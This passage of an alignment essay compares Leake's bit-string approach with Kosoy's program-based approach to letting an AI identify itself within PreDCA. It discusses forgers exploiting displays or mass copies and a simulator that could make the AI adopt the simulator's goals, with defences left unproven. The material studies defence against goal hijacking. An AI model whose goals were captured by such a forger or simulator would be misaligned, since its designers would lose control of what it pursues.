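Leake prefers bit strings because they are less abstract and because information theory gives guarantees about them. We can calculate how unlikely a gigabyte of random data is to recur by chance, but no similar calculation exists for "the agent that caused this AI". Leake also wanted to avoid having to build a complete theory of intelligence first, and did not expect Kosoy's research programme to finish in time. Leake also thought the "concerning philosophical ramifications" of Kosoy's form of Bayesianism cast doubt on the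 whole approach, but acknowledged that they might be temporary. If the monotonicity principle was one of them, the 2025 repair has weakened this objection.

The guarantee for bit strings covers the question file but not the AI's action, which nobody knows before launch. Looking for a program works better for the action, because the designers have the source code and the theory can cover every output the program might return. Drafts in memory and log entries don't need special treatment. If they depend on the output, they change with it, and the goal covers the effects of them all. A disk that only stores the AI's code doesn't count as running it, whereas a search for bit strings could wrongly identify that disk as the AI.

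Kosoy's choice also removes some of a forger's advantages. A forger can't gain weight by displaying the AI in a convenient format, because the hypotheses have no bridge rules for reading the display. Building a trillion identical copies, as in Wei Dai's example, doesn't help either, because the theory records only whether the world runs a program, not how often. The AI is also less inclined to believe strange laws that revolve around its own senses. For a dualist agent, "physics changes when every pixel of my camera goes black" is a short hypothesis, but a physicalist hypothesis would have to describe the camera in terms of fundamental physics, which makes the same idea very complicated.

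A simulation that actually runs the AI remains a threat. If the simulator created that copy of the AI, PreDCA may adopt the simulator's goals. Kosoy and Appel think some kind of consensus rule could defend against this, such as one that lets the AI act only when its leading hypotheses agree, but they haven't proved that it works.

Referring to the program also has a practical drawback, because the theory assumes that the AI knows its own source code exactly. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the code as an open problem. If a faulty chip or a late patch makes the machine run a slightly different program, setting the original program's output will change what the machine does only if the hypotheses connect the two programs.
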